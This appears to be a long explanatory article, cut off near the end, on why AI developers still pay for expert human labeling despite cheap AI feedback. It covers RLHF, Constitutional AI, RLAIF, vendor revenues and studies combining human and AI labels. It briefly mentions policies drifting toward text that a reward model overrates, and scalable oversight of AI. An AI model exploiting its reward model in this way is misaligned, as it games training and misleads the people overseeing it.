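# Paid expert labeling in the age of AI feedback: why AI developers still buy human judgment

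## How human judgments and AI judgments train a model

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is hard to use, because it continues text instead of answering questions. In post-training, developers address this by having the model produce answers, grading them, and adjusting the model toward the ones with good grades.

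At first, people did most of the grading. Data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit and manage these people, and sell their work to AI developers as data labeling. Models now do most of the grading. When developers train a model on judgments that it or another model made of its output, those judgments are called AI feedback, and they cost a small fraction of what a person charges. Yet developers pay the vendors more each year, and much of the money goes to domain experts such as doctors, lawyers, programmers and people with doctorates. One possible explanation is that developers need experts for the tasks AI feedback cannot yet supervise. Whether that is true depends on which parts of training people originally supplied and which of those parts models have taken over.

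### One prompt through RLHF

The standard way to train on human grades is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Later developers followed the approach OpenAI used for InstructGPT, which came out some months before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. One of the paper's sample prompts is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home.

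Say the model writes two such stories, and one of them forgets to send the bear home. A labeler reads both and marks the complete one as better. That mark is a preference, and it is all the labeler has to supply: no score out of ten, no improved story. (OpenAI's labelers in fact ranked between four and nine answers at a time, because a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.)

Training produces far more stories than anyone can read, so the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the preferences they have. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. The fitting rests on an assumption about what the numbers mean. If story A scores a and story B scores b, then:

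P(a labeler prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If A and B have equal scores, the labeler is equally likely to pick either. If A leads by one point, the labeler has a 73% chance of picking it, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The error for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. This is about 0.3 if the preferred story leads by one point and about 1.3 if it trails by one point, so the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly account for most of the adjustment.

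Then the language model writes a new story, the reward model gives it a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring stories more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model strays too far from its starting point, because training otherwise drifts toward strange text that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues fitted their reward model on about 33,000 prompts and ran this last stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. So even in plain RLHF, a model fitted to people's preferences, rather than a person, grades the attempts in the final stage.

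Those people were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI found through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that measured things like how well they spotted harmful text. The test didn't measure professional knowledge, so they would now be called generalist raters. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so a replacement for one of them only has to agree with the others about that often.

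### An AI judge in place of the labeler

Once a preference is recorded, training works the same way whether a human or an AI supplied it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, describes AI feedback as replacing only the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI does. That leaves open how closely the AI's choices match people's, and how the AI's biases affect the model trained on those choices.

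In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human judgments with AI judgments when training a model not to give harmful answers. For each comparison, they gave an AI judge (a language model that grades outputs) a conversation, two candidate replies labeled A and B, and one principle drawn at random from the 16 they had written, which they called the "constitution". One principle was to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers used the probabilities the judge assigned to A and B as the label, so a label could be 80/20 instead of all or nothing. They combined 182,831 of these AI comparisons on harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness to train a single reward model.

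An earlier training stage also used the principles. The model answered prompts, criticized each answer in light of a principle, and rewrote it. It was then trained on the rewrites.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with an AI judge supplying every preference. For summaries of Reddit posts, the judge read the post and two summaries and answered 1 or 2 to pick the better one. Unlike a careful rater, the judge was sometimes swayed by the order of the summaries. When the researchers swapped the order, their largest judge picked the same position again in 18% of cases, and their smallest in 56%. So they put each question to the judge twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. People who compared the resulting summarizers liked the AI-trained one as much as the human-trained one. The team also tried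 training without a reward model, having the judge score each attempt from 1 to 10 during training.

### A mechanical check, or a rubric

Some tasks can be scored without a human or AI judge. If a math problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's answer with it and give a reward of 1 or 0. *Tulu 3* (2024), on a family of openly released models, gave this method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and describes it as RLHF with the reward model replaced by a checking function. A verifiable reward can come from a known answer, a software test that the model's code must pass, a proof checker, or a rule about form. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the statistical review, gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A few lines of code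 can check the first letter of each sentence, but not whether the poem is good.

Training with verifiable rewards uses up problems, which affects who gets paid. The model attempts each problem many times, and training moves it toward the attempts that passed. If all of them pass, or none do, the model learns nothing from that problem. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. As the model improves, old problems drop out of that range, and somebody has to supply harder ones.

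Most professional work has no such check. For a legal memo or a treatment plan, developers can give the AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria for that task, each of which a response meets or fails. Lambert reprints one for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Its ten criteria include that the response names exactly five artifacts, that each comes from a different culture and period, and that the response as a whole conveys intrigue and mystery. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each criterion a weight and computes the reward from the weights of those the response meets. A rubric with a single criterion that a program can check is a verifiable reward.

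Rubrics also help where a right answer exists, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), because a score of 1 or 0 doesn't show anything about the reasoning behind the answer. But a rubric only reduces the judge's discretion. Although the museum rubric tags "intrigue" as a hard rule, it is still a matter of opinion, unlike a count of five.

### Three kinds of work under one name

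"Labeling" covers three different things people do to train a model. They set the task, such as a prompt, a math problem or a patient's case. They state what counts as good in written instructions, a rubric or a reference answer (a correct or exemplary solution to grade against). They also judge individual attempts at the task.

Later methods divide the work differently, but InstructGPT needed people to supply the prompts, set the standard and rank the outputs. Customers rarely sent in plain instructions, so for the earliest versions OpenAI asked labelers to write them. Researchers wrote detailed guidance on what to prefer, and labelers showed the standard by writing example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The labelers then ranked the model's own answers.

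| Method | Who sets the task | Who states what counts as good | Who judges the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (Ouyang and colleagues) | Customers and labelers | Researchers' instructions, labelers' model answers | Labelers, then a reward model fitted to their rankings |
| Constitutional AI, harmlessness (Bai and colleagues) | Crowdworkers, and a model copying their style | Researchers, in 16 principles | AI judge, then a reward model fitted to its choices and to human helpfulness labels |
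| RLAIF, summaries (Lee and colleagues) | Reddit users, through their posts | Researchers, in the judge's instructions | AI judge, usually through a reward model |
| Verifiable reward | Whoever writes the problem | Whoever supplies the answer or the test | A program |
| Rubric | Whoever writes the prompt | Whoever writes the rubric, a person or a model | AI judge |

AI feedback in its original form automated the judging, but people still wrote the standard. Bai and colleagues wrote their 16 principles by hand, in what they admit was a fairly ad hoc way. Lee and colleagues gave their AI judge definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage much like the ones a human rater would get.

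For Constitutional AI in 2022, crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to bait a model into saying something harmful. A language model that had seen human examples wrote another 140,335, about three-quarters of these prompts. This automated the writing of prompts, which is a separate job from judging responses. People still did some of the judging. Anthropic hired workers through Surge AI and collected more than 18,000 of their comparisons of the finished models to test whether the method had worked.

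### AI feedback as a form of oversight

Besides saving money, another motive was scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), this research looks for ways of evaluating models that still work once the models reach roughly human level.

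AI feedback counts as a simple form of this because a person's standard steers the training, but a model applies it far more often than the person could. Bai and colleagues gave "scaling supervision" as their first reason for trying it. Their conditions were that the supervising model keep up with the model it supervises and stay true to what people intended.

It is a simple form because the judge in these experiments contributed more through the number of comparisons it made than through insight. Crowdworkers could have read the same pairs of replies and picked the less harmful one, a task they had been doing for years. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) covers the harder version of the problem. Participants answered questions against a timer with the help of an AI assistant. Their instructions warned that the assistant was very reluctant to contradict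 itself, and that an early mistake could affect the rest of the conversation.

### What a label cost

Lee and colleagues compared the prices of human and AI preferences, though their figures are now out of date. In September 2023, Google Cloud's labeling service charged about $0.11 for every 50 words a person had to read. A Reddit post with two summaries ran to 304 words, so one human preference cost $0.67. They estimated that an AI preference cost $0.06, using OpenAI's price for GPT-4, although their own judge was Google's PaLM 2. This estimate counted 830 tokens of reading and 61 tokens of written reasoning, both doubled because the judge saw each pair of summaries in both orders.

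Collecting 100,000 labels would cost $67,000 with humans and $6,000 with AI. A company that trains frontier models could easily afford either, so the time saved may have mattered more. Lambert describes a typical contract for human preferences as weekly batches over six weeks, and a developer who changes the objective halfway through needs new labels. With an AI judge, the developer edits the principles and runs the judge again, which Bai and colleagues give as another reason for their method.

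Lee and colleagues point out that the estimate leaves out the cost of training the raters, setting up the AI judge, and hiring experts instead of a general crowd. The $0.67 is the price of having somebody read Reddit summaries, so it has little bearing on what a cardiologist would charge to read a treatment plan.

Other estimates show a wider gap in cost. *HRLAIF* (2024) estimates that having people compare nine answers to one prompt, with three annotators on each pair, costs about ¥150, while having an AI model do it costs ¥0.32. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and an AI preference costs less than a cent, so the ratio has grown from about eleven to one to at least a hundred to one. At those prices, 100,000 human labels cost from $100,000 to over $1 million, and the same number of AI labels costs less than $1,000.

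### The expectation

At these prices, it was natural to expect spending on human labels to fall. Bai and colleagues wrote that their methods could control a model's behavior "with far fewer human labels". They thought the helpfulness labels they still used were probably unnecessary too, and that developers might not need "an army of human red teamers", the people who try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Lee and colleagues suggested that AI feedback could overcome the limits on scaling RLHF.

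Neither team forecast anyone's budget, though. Cheaper judgments would lead to smaller budgets only if developers kept paying people mainly to judge models' attempts, and both papers give reasons to doubt that. Bai and colleagues wanted less human supervision, but of higher quality, and said explicitly that removing people was not the goal. In a statement on the ethics of their method, Lee and colleagues named medicine, law and employment as fields where human experts trained to apply strict policies should remain the gold standard.

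## The companies that sell expert work and what AI developers pay them

Developers spent more on human judgment even after AI judgments got cheaper. In 2024 the two largest data vendors, Surge AI and Scale AI, together took in about $2.1 billion. By June 2026 a younger rival, Mercor, was selling at a rate of $2 billion a year on its own. Few of these companies publish accounts, so the figures come from executives' statements, documents that reporters have seen and outsiders' estimates. The figures also measure different things, which makes some vendors look larger than they are.

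### Crowd labeling and a premium rival

Scale AI started in 2016 and sold labeling in bulk. Companies building self-driving cars needed people to draw boxes around stop signs and traffic cones, and Scale passed the work to workers around the world through a platform called Remotasks. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives Scale's prices as 2 cents per image and 6 cents per annotation. According to *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article in The Verge, Scale organized hundreds of thousands of workers to label data for cars, online shops and chatbots, and reached a valuation of nearly $14 billion.

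Almost anyone can find a stop sign in a photo, but RLHF workers have to judge a chatbot's answers, which takes a good grasp of the language and sometimes medical training. Edwin Chen founded Surge AI in 2020 to sell better labels, after being frustrated by bad ones in his jobs at Google, Facebook and Twitter. In 2022 Surge rechecked a Google dataset of Reddit posts sorted by emotion. Workers in India had filed the sarcastic "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" under love, and Surge judged 30% of the labels severely wrong, according to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies.

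Surge charges anywhere from 50% more than its competitors to ten times as much. In 2024 it made $1.2 billion with 250 employees, while Scale made $870 million with about four times as many. (Neither count includes the contractors who do the labeling, of whom Surge has more than a million.)

Chen started Surge with his savings and has never raised money from outside investors, so the company has had little reason to disclose its finances. Contrary Research found no revenue figure later than 2024. Forbes estimated Surge's value at $24 billion in September 2025. According to press reports that year, Surge was discussing an investment that would value it at $15 billion or $30 billion, but it had not announced a deal by August 2026.

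### Meta's stake in Scale

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, without voting rights, and hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its own AI lab. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion. Scale's other large customers, which competed with Meta, now doubted that Scale could stay neutral. Contrary Research reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts. Demand for Handshake, then a new vendor, tripled overnight.

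Scale laid off 200 employees that July, about 14% of its staff. But its finance chief, quoted in Newsio's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025), said the data business had grown every month since the deal. In September Jason Droege, who had taken over from Wang, said Scale was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All four had reportedly ended their contracts, so they either came back quickly or never fully left.

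In Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025), Droege said Scale was also moving beyond labeling into AI applications and services, with a focus on government. Scale expects applications to become its main source of revenue, so its total revenue is becoming a less reliable measure of what developers spend on human work.

Sources disagree about Scale's 2025 revenue. Latka's *Scale AI revenue, valuation & funding* (2026), a database entry, lists $2 billion and cites Wikipedia. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Scale expected to make $2 billion that year. In February 2026, *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026) reported that 2025 was Scale's best year so far and that the company had reached a run rate (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $1 billion. A company that made $2 billion in 2025 would have passed that run rate long before, so Latka's figure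 is probably the earlier forecast listed as actual revenue.

Scale's valuation has also dropped. Stock Analysis' *Scale AI Stock* (2026) valued the company at about $11 billion on November 30, 2026, based on a price for its privately held shares. But Meta's payment had also secured Wang, so the business alone may never have been worth $29 billion.

### Recruiters and a software company join the trade

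Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting business. Its three founders, then 19, matched software engineers abroad with American startups. The first client paid $500 a week for a developer, and Mercor kept roughly 30%, according to Contrary Research. To handle more applicants, Mercor built an AI system that interviews each one for 20 minutes.

In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers to produce training data for chatbots that write code. The engineers began to complain about missed pay, and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, decided to bypass Scale and sell directly to AI developers. By March 2025, three months before Meta's deal, Mercor had a run rate of $100 million. By September it was over $450 million (SiliconANGLE, 2025), possibly helped by the customers who had left Scale.

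Handshake had run a job site for college students since 2014 and could reach 18 million students and alumni. Data vendors came to it in 2024 looking for experts, and early in 2025 it began selling expert work itself. The Information, a technology news site, reported that its run rate from AI training was $5 million to $10 million a few months after it started, $550 million in January 2026 and nearly $1 billion soon after. These figures include the money Handshake passes on to the experts.

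The Verge had reported that Handshake's run rate was $150 million in November 2025. Either Handshake's sales more than tripled in two months, or the earlier figure left out the share of revenue paid to experts.

The staffing company micro1 started by vetting software engineers. By August 2026 its gross run rate was $500 million, five times what it had been eight months earlier. Investors had put in only about $42 million, which Contrary Research takes as evidence that others can copy this business without much capital.

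Researchers from Stanford founded Snorkel AI in 2019 to sell software that automated much of the labeling, using statistical methods they had developed. In 2025 the company switched to selling finished datasets, and it now relies on tens of thousands of human experts to make the tasks in them. Deutscher (2026), in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, quotes Snorkel's chief executive as saying that the company had grown more than eighteenfold, to a run rate of $375 million, since launching the new service nearly a year earlier.

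| Vendor | Earlier business | Latest revenue figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Recruiting software engineers | $2 billion | Gross run rate, June 2026 |
| Surge AI | None (labeling from the start) | $1.2 billion | Revenue for all of 2024 |
| Scale AI | Crowd labeling of images | About $1 billion | Run rate, reported in February 2026; includes AI applications |
| Handshake | Job site for students | Nearly $1 billion | Gross run rate from AI training, 2026 |
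| micro1 | Staffing | $500 million | Gross run rate, August 2026 |
| Snorkel AI | Labeling software | $375 million | Run rate, September 2026 |

The table can't be used to rank the companies, because Surge's figure is two years old and covers a full year, while each of the others is extrapolated from a single month.

### What Mercor's figures measure

Depending on the measure, Mercor makes $2 billion a year, $614 million in half a year, or about a third of that. It is the only vendor with enough public figures to compare all three measures.

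Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents seen by The Information. That was 70% more than it took in during all of 2025, so its 2025 revenue was about $361 million.

The $2 billion is a run rate. The Information explains that startups typically calculate "annualized revenue" by multiplying the past month's revenue by twelve, so $2 billion in June means about $167 million for that month. Mercor's revenue averaged only $102 million a month from January to June, but the two figures are consistent because the company was growing so fast. Foody told Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, that the run rate had doubled from $1 billion in four months. A company growing at that rate would take in roughly $600 million over the half-year, or about $100 million a month.

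Foody and others also call this number annual recurring revenue (ARR), a term from subscription software. But Mercor mostly bills for contractors' hours, so the revenue isn't guaranteed to recur. Run rate can also differ greatly from actual revenue, even when business is good. Foody announced a run rate of $500 million in September 2025, and Mercor's revenue for that year was about $361 million.

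Net revenue is what Mercor keeps after paying the experts. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's article, has the best figures for this and puts the experts' share at about two-thirds. So of the $614 million, experts received about $410 million and Mercor kept about $205 million. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as experts' pay, was about 27% in 2025 and rose to 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

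These margins agree fairly well with an older report that Mercor adds about 35% to what it pays a contractor. With that markup, an expert who earns $85 an hour costs the customer about $115, and Mercor keeps 26% of the bill. At a margin of 33%, the same hour would cost about $127.

Gross revenue is the amount developers pay for human work, but net revenue is a better basis for judging what the vendor is worth. In November 2026 Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. The new valuation is ten times Mercor's gross run rate in June but about thirty times its net run rate. Riley (2026) notes in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that some of the $750 million went to employees who sold their shares, and that the company has not said how much.

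Mercor forecasts slower growth than it has had recently. It told investors to expect a run rate of $2.8 billion at the end of 2026, which would be a 40% rise in six months, after the run rate doubled in four months. It also forecast a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, which would require it to pay experts a much smaller share of its revenue.

### A few large customers

Companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, paid Mercor about $560 million in the first half of 2026, or about 91% of its revenue. Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Surge also depends on a few buyers. Meta spent $150 million with it in 2024, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. At those rates, the two would account for about a fifth of Surge's 2024 revenue.

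The Information reports that individual teams at AI developers, or even individual researchers, often sign their own contracts with data startups, for anywhere from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions. Anthropic has tried many vendors this way, while OpenAI has a central data team. A new vendor can therefore reach a run rate of $10 million quickly, but it can also lose customers quickly because they already buy from its rivals.

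In August 2020 the Australian labeling company Appen was worth more than $4.3 billion, and five technology companies supplied 80% of its revenue. By late 2025 its shares had lost 97% of their value.

In March 2026, hackers took an estimated four terabytes of Mercor's data, including contractors' passport scans and Social Security numbers, and records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta sets up its reinforcement learning. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, counts Meta as a lost customer, but Foody told Lazarus that "every frontier lab" had expanded its relationship with Mercor since the breach. Foody's claim can only be right if Meta doesn't count as a frontier lab. Still, Mercor's run rate doubled over those months, so other customers more than made up for Meta.

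Mercor wants to depend less on these companies. It forecasts that they will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with the rest coming from AI startups and large companies outside the AI industry. It already lists the bank Citi as a customer. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to sell to Chinese developers, Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The six largest Chinese AI labs already spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors, according to Contrary Research.

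### What the experts earn

In August 2026, Surge's hiring subsidiary, Data Annotation, advertised pay of $25 to $50 an hour for generalist work and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance. Most of its competitors hire in poorer countries at about $5 an hour, according to Contrary Research.

Mercor paid its experts an average of $85 an hour in October 2025, and some specialists earned up to $200. *I Work in Hollywood*, an essay about television writers who now train AI, describes how its author signed up after another writer mentioned that Mercor was paying $150 an hour.

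Experts can earn much less per hour than the advertised rate. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes mathematicians who signed up to write problems at $50 an hour. Half of their tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. If the model solved a new problem quickly, the platform judged it too easy and paid nothing for the time spent writing it. That rule suits the developer, who needs hard problems, but the mathematician goes unpaid when the model is better than expected.

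Few experts can be doing this work full-time. In October 2025 Mercor paid a little over $1.5 million a day to about 30,000 active contractors. That comes to about $50 each a day, or 35 minutes of work at the average rate. Mercor now advertises a network of more than five million experts, but only about 30,000 work in a given week, according to 2026 reporting excerpted by the research blog beSpacific.

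There isn't much evidence on whether pay is rising. The Verge described vendors as competing by offering ever more distinguished experts at ever higher rates. But it also put pay at Data Annotation at around $30 an hour in 2025, which is within the range the company advertised for generalists the following August. Mercor's 2025 average likewise falls within Data Annotation's 2026 range for specialists. If rates have stayed roughly level, the vendors' growth comes mostly from selling more hours of expert work.

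### Estimates of the total

The Verge reported in 2025 that investors and people in the industry estimated AI developers' spending on training data at over $10 billion that year, with "five or so companies" accounting for the vast majority. It said the estimates were rough and that there were no good statistics.

The known vendors' figures add up to much less than that. Scale (about $1 billion for 2025), Mercor ($361 million), the developer-staffing company Turing (about $300 million) and Surge ($1.2 billion in 2024) total about $2.9 billion. Handshake, micro1 and the other smaller vendors with known figures would add only a few hundred million. Surge may have grown a great deal since 2024, and many vendors have no published figures. The estimate may also include other kinds of data, or it may be too high.

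Vendor revenue also excludes labeling that developers do themselves. When a developer has its own doctors or programmers do this work, it pays for it through salaries. Cohere, an AI developer that was one of Surge's first customers, moved its labeling in-house in 2023. Uber dropped Scale after the Meta deal and began labeling its own data. In 2025, OpenAI also stopped buying from Surge, but it kept its contracts with Mercor and another vendor, Invisible Technologies, so it changed suppliers rather than moving the work in-house.

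Adding up vendors' revenue can also overstate what AI developers spend, because vendors sell to each other. When Scale hired engineers through Mercor in 2024, an AI developer's payment to Scale could count as revenue for both companies. Some revenue also comes from outside AI development. Scale has sold labeling to General Motors, and Surge's customers include the US Army.

Published market estimates are too low. One report puts the whole data labeling market at $2.6 billion in 2026, rising to about $7 billion in 2031, but Mercor and Handshake alone had a combined run rate of about $3 billion by mid-2026. Another report, which also counts data collection, projects growth from $3.8 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2030. Scale and Surge would have made up more than half of its 2024 figure.

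Contrary Research used another method to estimate $35 billion to $70 billion. It started from the roughly $700 billion that five large technology companies are investing in 2026, counted half of that as spending on computing, and assumed that companies spend 10% to 20% as much on data as on computing. The 10% to 20% figure comes from the chief executive of Turing, whose company sells data, and Contrary Research warns that this is not a neutral source. A bigger problem is that much of the $700 billion pays for data centers that run finished models or that the companies rent out to others, and neither use requires buying training data.

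AI developers rarely disclose what they spend. According to Contrary Research, Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion in one year on RL environments, which are simulated workplaces or programs where a model attempts tasks and is scored automatically. Anthropic may not have budgeted that amount, but it would nearly equal Surge's entire 2024 revenue.

### Human data compared with compute

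Computing power, or compute, is the other large cost of training a model, and estimates of how it compares with the cost of human data differ widely. Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labeling cost 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. The figure from Turing's chief executive, 10% to 20% of compute spending, would make compute five to ten times as expensive as data.

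Most of the difference comes from what each counts as compute. Zhu and Kang compared the total 2024 revenue of the major labeling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the cost of the final training runs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. A final training run is the one that produces the released model. They say they left out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centers. If they used the revenue figures given above for Scale and Surge, all of those final runs together cost only around $700 million.

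Both ratios could be true if final runs took up about 3% to 6% of a developer's computing budget. Data that cost three times as much as those runs would then cost 10% to 20% as much as all compute.

The data side of Zhu and Kang's ratio includes work that the compute side leaves out. Vendor revenue covers everything customers bought that year, including data for experiments, for models that developers never released and for self-driving cars. A fair comparison would either include the experiments' compute or exclude their data.

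Zhu and Kang's growth figures need even more caution. They report that labeling costs grew by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew by a factor of 1.3. Scale and Surge alone took in about $2.1 billion in 2024, so if the total had grown 88-fold, the whole industry would have made about $24 million in 2023. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that the increase comes largely from Mercor's jump from $1 million to $100 million, and they don't expect such growth to continue. Mercor's figures were also run rates, and the company only announced the $100 million in early 2025.

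Zhu and Kang also looked at two models whose developers published details of their training. MiniMax-M1 used about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 training examples for its reinforcement learning. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. For SkyRL-SQL, a small model that writes database queries, they estimated that 600 examples would have cost $60,000, compared with $360 for compute. They note that the data would still cost more than the compute if their data estimates were ten times too high.

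But the $14 million is what MiniMax's data would have cost if people had labeled all 140,000 examples. Zhu and Kang mention that the answers could instead be copied from another model. AI judgments cost less than a cent each in 2026, so having a model grade every example once would cost under $1,400.

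## Human labeling that AI feedback has already replaced

Replacing a person with an AI judge saves money only if the resulting model is just as good. By 2023, researchers had good evidence that models trained with AI judges were just as good at everyday tasks, such as summarizing a post or holding a polite conversation, and at least one family of open models is now trained without new human comparisons. It is much less clear how many raters have lost work to AI, because the best-known layoffs have other plausible causes.

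### Summaries and conversations

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. For each task, they took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had an AI judge compare the same pairs. They trained one copy of a small model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. A third copy, the baseline, got no preference training. People then ranked the copies' answers.

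| How often people preferred | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The AI-trained model to the baseline | 71% | 63% |
| The human-trained model to the baseline | 73% | 64% |
| The AI-trained model to the human-trained one | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between human and AI labels here is statistically significant. For harmless conversation, people rated each reply by itself. They judged 88% of replies harmless for the model trained on AI labels, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline.

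Both trained models wrote longer answers than the baseline, and people may have preferred them partly for their length. Both still beat the baseline after the researchers corrected for length. The researchers also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but after the same correction neither human nor AI labels improved the model much. Because human labels helped so little there, a tie between the two kinds of label on that dataset is not informative.

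The judge was much larger than the model in training, so the small model might just have been learning from a better one. To check this, the team repeated the summary experiment with a judge of the same size, and people still preferred the result to the baseline 68% of the time. For helpful conversation, the team had a model score its own answers during training, and people preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. So an AI judge doesn't have to be better than the model it grades, at least on tasks like these, perhaps because grading an answer is easier than writing one.

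The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still cited these results in 2026. According to Lambert's textbook of the same title, developers first used AI judges to label preferences, then also to evaluate models, and more recently to grade answers against rubrics.

### Pairs that still need a person

Lee and colleagues also tried combining human and AI labels, and found no improvement over human labels alone. Later researchers got better results from combining them by choosing which pairs people should label.

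*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mix of human and AI labels, and uses the predictions to decide which pairs to send to people and which to a model. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) points out that the experiments tested reward models and had them pick the best of several answers, but did not show whether the gains carry over to a language model trained on the labels.

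Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did train language models in *RLTHF*. They had GPT-4o label every pair in the Reddit summaries and the same Anthropic conversations that Lee and colleagues used. Then they fitted a reward model to those labels and sorted the pairs by how strongly its scores supported each label.

On easy pairs, GPT-4o's labels follow consistent patterns, so the reward model learns them and agrees strongly. When the reward model disagrees with a label, either the pair is hard or GPT-4o mislabeled it. The method reverses the labels with the strongest disagreement without human review and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and the AI labels that seem most reliable, and repeats the cycle.

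With GPT-4o's labels alone, the reward model agreed with the human preference on 74.7% of test conversations. After people labeled pairs equal to 6% of the dataset, agreement rose to 89.6%. On summaries, human labels equal to 7% of the dataset raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs barely helped. The procedure also needed human labels, since five rounds without them raised agreement on conversations only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

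The researchers then trained language models on each set of labels and measured how often the results beat a baseline:

| Labels used for training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues think the targeted mixture beat the all-human labels because their method filters out noisy labels, which an all-human dataset keeps. But another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged these comparisons, and people might have ranked the results differently.

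The 49.2% means AI labels alone didn't improve the model on conversations, whereas Lee and colleagues found them as good as human labels. It is hard to say why their findings differ, because the two studies used different AI judges and training methods, and Lee and colleagues had people evaluate the results.

The 6–7% figure may also be optimistic for other data. A reward model can agree with human labels about 90% of the time only if those labels are fairly consistent, but InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

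Xu and colleagues designed the method for companies that want to adapt a model to their needs. They argue that the pairs that are difficult for an AI judge are often the most important ones for a specialized task, and that sometimes only the company's own experts may see the data. The method cuts the number of human labels by more than nine-tenths, but the remaining labels are the difficult ones, and in a field like medicine they would probably require an expert.

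Several papers from 2026 study how best to use a small number of human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that a person prefers an answer and the probability that an AI judge does. Collecting more AI labels doesn't remove this bias. If people prefer answer A 60% of the time and the judge prefers it 80% of the time, a million AI labels will only give a more precise estimate of the 80%. A few hundred human labels are enough to detect the difference.

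Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, consider how to split a fixed budget between collecting correct answers from people and collecting their preferences between AI answers. *Who Should We Listen to More?* addresses whose preferences count. Its method uses a limited number of human labels on selected comparisons and AI labels on the rest. The paper evaluates the result by how well it serves several personas, or types of user.

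### How Olmo 3 does without human comparisons

Open models show most clearly how far AI feedback can go, because some of their developers publish the training data. For its Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI had many models answer each prompt and an AI judge compare the answers.

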